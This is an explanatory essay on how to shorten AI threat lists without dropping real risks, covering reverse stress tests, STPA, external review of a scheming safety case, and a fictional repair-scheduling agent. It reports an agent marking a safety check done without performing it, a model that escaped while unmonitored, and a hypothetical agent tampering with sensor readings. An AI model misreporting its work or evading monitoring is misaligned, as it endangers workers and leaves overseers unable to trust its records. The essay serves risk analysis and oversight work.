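To find out for certain whether a model could copy itself and survive on the internet, researchers would have to give it real servers and money, let it try, and see whether people could shut it down. If the model succeeded, the experiment would have caused the disaster it was meant to study. Uuk and colleagues conclude that, for the most dangerous properties, responsible research may never achieve high external validity, meaning results that hold outside the test setting. Weak evidence would then partly reflect a limit on what researchers can safely test, so Uuk and colleagues advise regulators not to expect the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk. OpenAI has stopped tracking autonomous replication until its threat models mature, which this limit could delay or prevent.

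The limit only partly explains their verdict. No assessment scored "reasonable" for external validity, but under their rules a study could still reach the top grade with "reasonable" scores for construct and content validity. Only one of the 25 did, and it found evidence against situational awareness. Content validity was the more common obstacle, and the other 24 all fell short on it. Researchers could safely fix much of this shortfall, for example by testing more kinds of deception or comparing threatening stories with harmless ones.

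Someone could also misuse the argument to excuse a lack of evidence for any frightening claim. But it applies only to tests that are too dangerous to run, and many steps towards a catastrophe can be tested safely. The two studies of autonomous replication disagreed. One found that models could copy themselves in a limited setting, and the other found that they still lacked some of the necessary skills. Researchers can repeat both kinds of test in closed systems as models improve. If new models kept failing them, or if deception became rarer as training improved, people should lower their estimates of the risk. Carlsmith says he would be a lot less worried, at least about the next 50 years, if he learned that even one of his premises was false.

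## How can a list of threats be shortened without losing real ones?

Planners with 200 scenarios and time to study 20 have to drop most of them. They are less likely to drop a real danger if they look for missing scenarios first, estimate likelihood late, and record each decision so that someone can reverse it. Engineers, bank supervisors and emergency planners have methods for doing this, although there is little evidence that most of these methods prevent wrong exclusions.

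### Impact and preparedness first

In January 2021 the British government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the risk assessment that had left out a coronavirus pandemic. One of its questions, listed in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *NSRA Methodology Review* (2023), was whether to plan for "pandemic influenza" alone or for several kinds of pandemic. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, the public version of the review, recommends a range of scenarios for each serious risk. It also proposes a way of ranking risks that doesn't begin with likelihood:

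1. Gather data, the people who would have to respond, and a map of how the risks affect one another.
2. Write several scenarios for each risk. Floods, for example, could strike a city or farmland, last days or weeks, and cut off the power or not.
3. Work out the harm in each scenario. Separate the consequences that many risks share, such as deaths and power cuts, from those specific to one risk.
4. Judge how well prepared the country is for each consequence, and name who is responsible.
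5. Plot impact against preparedness, and start with the risks that have high impact and low preparedness.

This order makes it harder to drop a severe risk because of a poor guess about its probability. Under it, British planners in 2019 would have had to ask what the country could do about a new disease that spread as easily as influenza. Britain had no large testing and tracing system, so that disease would probably have ranked near the top of the list.

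The Academy tested the approach only on flooding, a familiar hazard with good records, so nobody knows how well it works for new hazards. The approach also takes a lot of work, because the 2019 assessment already had more than 130 risks with one scenario each. It covers every risk with a "non-zero likelihood", so it excludes almost nothing, and even a Pascal's mugging would stay on the list. The Academy accepts that likelihood still matters, especially for natural hazards and for risks where the country could not expand its response quickly. The Royal Academy of Engineering has since said that the government is piloting an approach that considers preparedness.

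### Grouping scenarios by the response they need

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose shortening the list of preparations instead of the list of scenarios. Many AI crises would require a government to do the same things, such as ordering a data centre to shut down a runaway model. A scenario that is too unlikely to justify its own plan can still add to the case for an ability that 20 other scenarios need.

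They began with four classes of crisis, which were loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each class they chose three either-or questions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. This guards against a list dominated by one concern, such as the 15 scenarios the United States once used for national emergency planning, 12 of which involved terrorism.

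Raters then compare each government capability with each scenario. They ask whether the capability would help, whether a competent government could use it in time without preparing, and whether the response would fail without it. If it would help, they also rate its effectiveness and side effects. Officials can use these ratings to identify the capabilities that help in the most scenarios, or those needed only in the worst scenarios.

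In a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 rated capabilities, with no substitute for any of the 12. However, the team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities it had listed, rated each at most twice, and did the rating itself. It therefore doesn't put much weight on the rankings. The team also acknowledges that leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral. If a library contains twice as many cyberattacks as epidemics, cyberattacks will count twice as much.

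### Starting from the failure

A reverse stress test starts with a failure and asks what could cause it. The method comes from banking, where an ordinary stress test starts with a recession or market crash and estimates the bank's losses. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026) quotes the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, as saying that reverse stress tests should "uncover hidden risks and interactions among risks". Under the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse Stress Testing*, British banks must identify circumstances that would make their business plans unviable and assess how likely those circumstances are. If the risk is unacceptably high, they must act to reduce it.

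In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) ran a reverse stress test with 110 banks. Each bank had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would reduce its core capital ratio, a measure of its cushion against losses, by at least three percentage points (ECB Banking Supervision, *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*, 2026). The banks came up with a wide variety of wars, sanctions, energy shortages and cyberattacks. Many planned similar emergency measures, which may work less well if all the banks take them at once. The ECB would have had trouble noticing this from one bank's plan. To limit the extra work, it let the exercise replace a reverse stress test that the banks already had to do that year.

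The method does not guarantee imaginative answers. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, and other common choices were the war in Ukraine and tensions over Taiwan. All of these were already in the news. Some banks had to assume extreme shocks to reach the target. The ECB points out that such a bank may be very safe, or its model may underestimate the damage.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that reverse stress tests matter most when analysts can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance, which it considers normal for AI agents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer that starts with catastrophic outcomes and maps the pathways to them. Working backwards in this way can uncover a forgotten cause, but not an outcome missing from the starting list. *Adapting Probabilistic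 Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) therefore combines it with working forwards from what a system can do.

A premortem also starts from failure but takes much less time, about an hour. Before a team commits to a plan, the leader says that a year has passed and the plan has failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why, then the group collects the reasons and decides which to investigate. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise. It mainly brings out doubts that people already have, because it lets a junior engineer mention one that might otherwise seem disloyal. There is little research on whether it finds real failures that other methods miss. A reason that is easy to imagine may also be wrong, so the team still has to check it.

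### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In traditional hazard analysis, engineers mostly look for what could break. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each component could fail and score the consequences. Fault trees, like the one AECL drew for the Therac-25, start from the accident instead. Both methods can miss accidents in which every part does what its designers intended.

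Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for those accidents. Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the investigation of the Therac-25, has developed it since 2004. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. Next they diagram who or what controls each process, including the commands and feedback. For each command, they ask when giving it, omitting it, or mistiming it would be dangerous. Finally, they work out how each unsafe command could come about. They don't need failure rates to do this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that an unsafe command can occur even when every component involved is working properly.

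*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA to AI and derives a rule that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities. OpenAI broke a rule of this kind before the Hugging Face breach by not monitoring the model that later escaped. An analyst using STPA would have asked when leaving a run unmonitored would be dangerous, whether or not anyone thought an escape likely. The question would have helped only if the analyst's diagram included test runs.

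*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with the two older methods. Twenty-one students, in three groups of seven, analysed three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of a collision. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements but took longer. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use. This is decent evidence that STPA helps beginners find more requirements, but the experiment did not test whether the extra ones would have prevented accidents. A paper on the NRC's website also concludes that STPA can be more effective for hazards with systemic causes, and cites research independent of the method's developers.

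STPA makes a list longer, so it has to come before the screen. People who leave a controller or a source of feedback out of the STPA diagram will miss the hazards connected with it.

### Making exclusion reversible

Even a team that screens its list carefully will drop some real dangers. It can recover more of them if it records every dropped scenario, along with the reason for dropping it, the evidence, the date, the person responsible, and what observations would justify reconsidering it. Each entry takes only a few minutes to write. At Oroville, a form with a field for the records checked might have prompted someone to look at the geological map.

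The list also needs to be reviewed on a schedule. British banks have to document their reverse stress tests, have senior managers approve them every year, and update them sooner if markets or the economy change substantially. The Royal Academy of Engineering suggests setting the review interval by how fast a risk changes, so planners would review cyberattacks more often than floods. It also recommends a review after any serious event or near miss, in the country or abroad, and a record of what has changed since the last assessment.

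The observations that reopen a case should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether they had happened. "A model completes this task in any of ten attempts" is much better than the vague "significant new evidence", because a tester can report it without persuading anyone that the scenario is plausible. Mengesha and colleagues call such agreed observations signposts, and warn that a scenario list without signposts goes out of date, as the terrorism-heavy American list did.

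### What outsiders noticed

People are often poor at spotting what is missing from a list they wrote. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company argued that an AI model would have to be very stealthy and understand its own situation well to do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

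*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that the safety case had overlooked ways harm could occur. Some severe accidents at other companies had needed no stealth, only one faulty change that ordinary checks failed to stop. The safety case also left unclear whether it covered combinations of risks, such as a person misusing a model that has harmful goals of its own.

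The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They first read the safety case separately, then developed their own routes to harm and wrote arguments against the case. They recommend that reviewers do some of this analysis before reading the developer's version, so that it doesn't limit what they think of. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, which helps counter the developer's bias but could also make reviewers too harsh. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, which would call for a lower standard.

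The reviewers also recommend that a safety case state what behaviour would invalidate it. This matters because the case relied on models lacking some of the abilities that developers are trying to improve. The reviewers could find the gaps only because DeepMind had published its reasoning, which they praise as unusually explicit.

Britain is also bringing in independent experts to examine the most significant risks in its national assessment, through a programme that the minister Dan Jarvis described in *UK Resilience Academy* (2026), a parliamentary answer. The experts are unlikely to notice a risk that was wrongly excluded unless they also see the ones officials left out.

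### Writers and underwriters

American insurers have to estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. One official exercise described a car bomb scattering radioactive material in Atlanta, and gave the street corner, the time and the wind direction. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar routine for AI. One team writes detailed catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates the probability and cost of each. Decision-makers combine the results, and the teams repeat the process.

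A simple version of the model is

total loss by time t = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

where N is the number of catastrophes by that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. An estimate based only on past events leaves out every kind of catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Suppose the known kinds have a combined chance of 1 per cent a year and an average loss of $5 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If the writers add a catastrophe with a one-in-1,000 chance and a loss of $200 billion, the total chance rises by only a tenth, but the expected loss rises fivefold to $250 million.

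Keeping the teams separate should stop writers from exaggerating the probability of their own stories, and it makes someone estimate the probability of even the most frightening ones. But Carpenter and colleagues want the stories to be highly detailed, and the experiments on vivid scenarios suggest that detail could lead the underwriters to overestimate the stories' probability. The underwriters would also have few real AI catastrophes to compare their estimates with. The proposal's support comes from a mathematical model, not a trial.

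Twenty-two experts at a 2026 workshop identified similar gaps. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report that established methods assume people can specify in advance how a system might fail, which they can rarely do for general-purpose AI. Most work on AI catastrophes describes scenarios without systematically comparing their probabilities. Researchers also haven't agreed on how much of the range of risks to cover, how detailed each model should be, how to validate it or how to keep track of its assumptions. Europe's Code of Practice calls for companies to use "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term.

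### From a tester's report to a decision

Lintel, a fictional company, sells an AI agent that schedules repairs to power lines. Before a crew goes out, the agent is supposed to check that the line is off. In one of 40 trial runs, a tester notices that the agent has marked the check as done without doing it.

The tester writes this up in the form that *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends, listing the initial hazard, the conditions, the events in order, the barriers that might stop them and the final harm. Lintel then spends more time on the scenario as it learns more.

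| Step | Time | What Lintel learns |
|---|---|---|
| Write the scenario | 1 hour | The agent skips the check, a dispatcher trusts its record, and a worker touches a live line |
| Judge impact and preparedness | 1 hour | Someone could die, and the dispatcher has no other source of information |
| Group by response | 1 hour | Two minor reports, about outdated maps and altered records, need the same protection |
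| Work back from a crew on a live line | 1 day | Someone could switch the line on again after a proper check |
| Run more trials | 1 week | The agent skips the check in 6 of 400 runs |
| Ask an outside engineer | 2 days | Crews may skip their own voltage test when the record looks complete |

Lintel estimates the probability only at this point. Its customers do 3,000 repairs a year, so a skip rate of 1.5 per cent means 45 missed checks. Past checks found a live line once in 300 repairs, so missed checks would send a crew to a live line about 0.15 times a year. If the crews' own tests miss one live line in 1,000, the chance of an accident is about one in 6,700 a year. If crews who trust the record miss one in 50, it is about one in 330. Lintel's cutoff for fatal accidents is one in 1,000, which falls between the two estimates.

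Lintel keeps the scenario. For $40,000, it can show the dispatcher a reading from a sensor on the line and block any job that lacks a reading. The reading would reveal an outdated map, an altered record or a line that someone has switched back on, so Lintel doesn't have to decide which estimate is right.

It drops a more dramatic scenario, in which the agent tampers with the sensor readings. The written reason is that the agent has no access to the sensor system and has not tried to get any in the 440 trials. A named engineer will review the case every six months and reopen it if anyone gives the agent access, if a log shows an attempt, or if Lintel switches to a new model.

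### Won't the list grow forever?

A threat list could grow without limit if anyone can add to it and nothing is permanently removed. Language models can now write scenarios far faster than people can check them. Mengesha and colleagues describe a small library of 28 scenarios and 65 capabilities, which still produces 1,820 pairings. With up to five judgements per pairing, one rater could have to make 9,100. The researchers identify expert time as the main constraint.

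The usual answer is to spend little time on each scenario at first and more as evidence arrives. Suppose a team spends 15 minutes on each of 1,000 scenarios, an eight-hour day on each of the 100 that look most important, and a 160-hour month on each of ten of those. This takes 250 + 800 + 1,600 = 2,650 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's work. Studying all 1,000 for a month each would take 160,000 hours.

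The 15-minute look could become another plausibility filter. The team can reduce that risk by asking at this stage how bad the harm would be and whether anyone could cope with it, rather than whether the story sounds likely. It can also estimate how many scenarios were wrongly dropped at the first stage by studying a random sample of the 900 for a full day each. If none of 20 sampled scenarios deserves more work, the true share that does could still be as high as about 14 per cent, or roughly 125 scenarios (at 95 per cent confidence). Finding none in a sample of 60 would lower that limit to about 5 per cent, but the study would take 480 hours.
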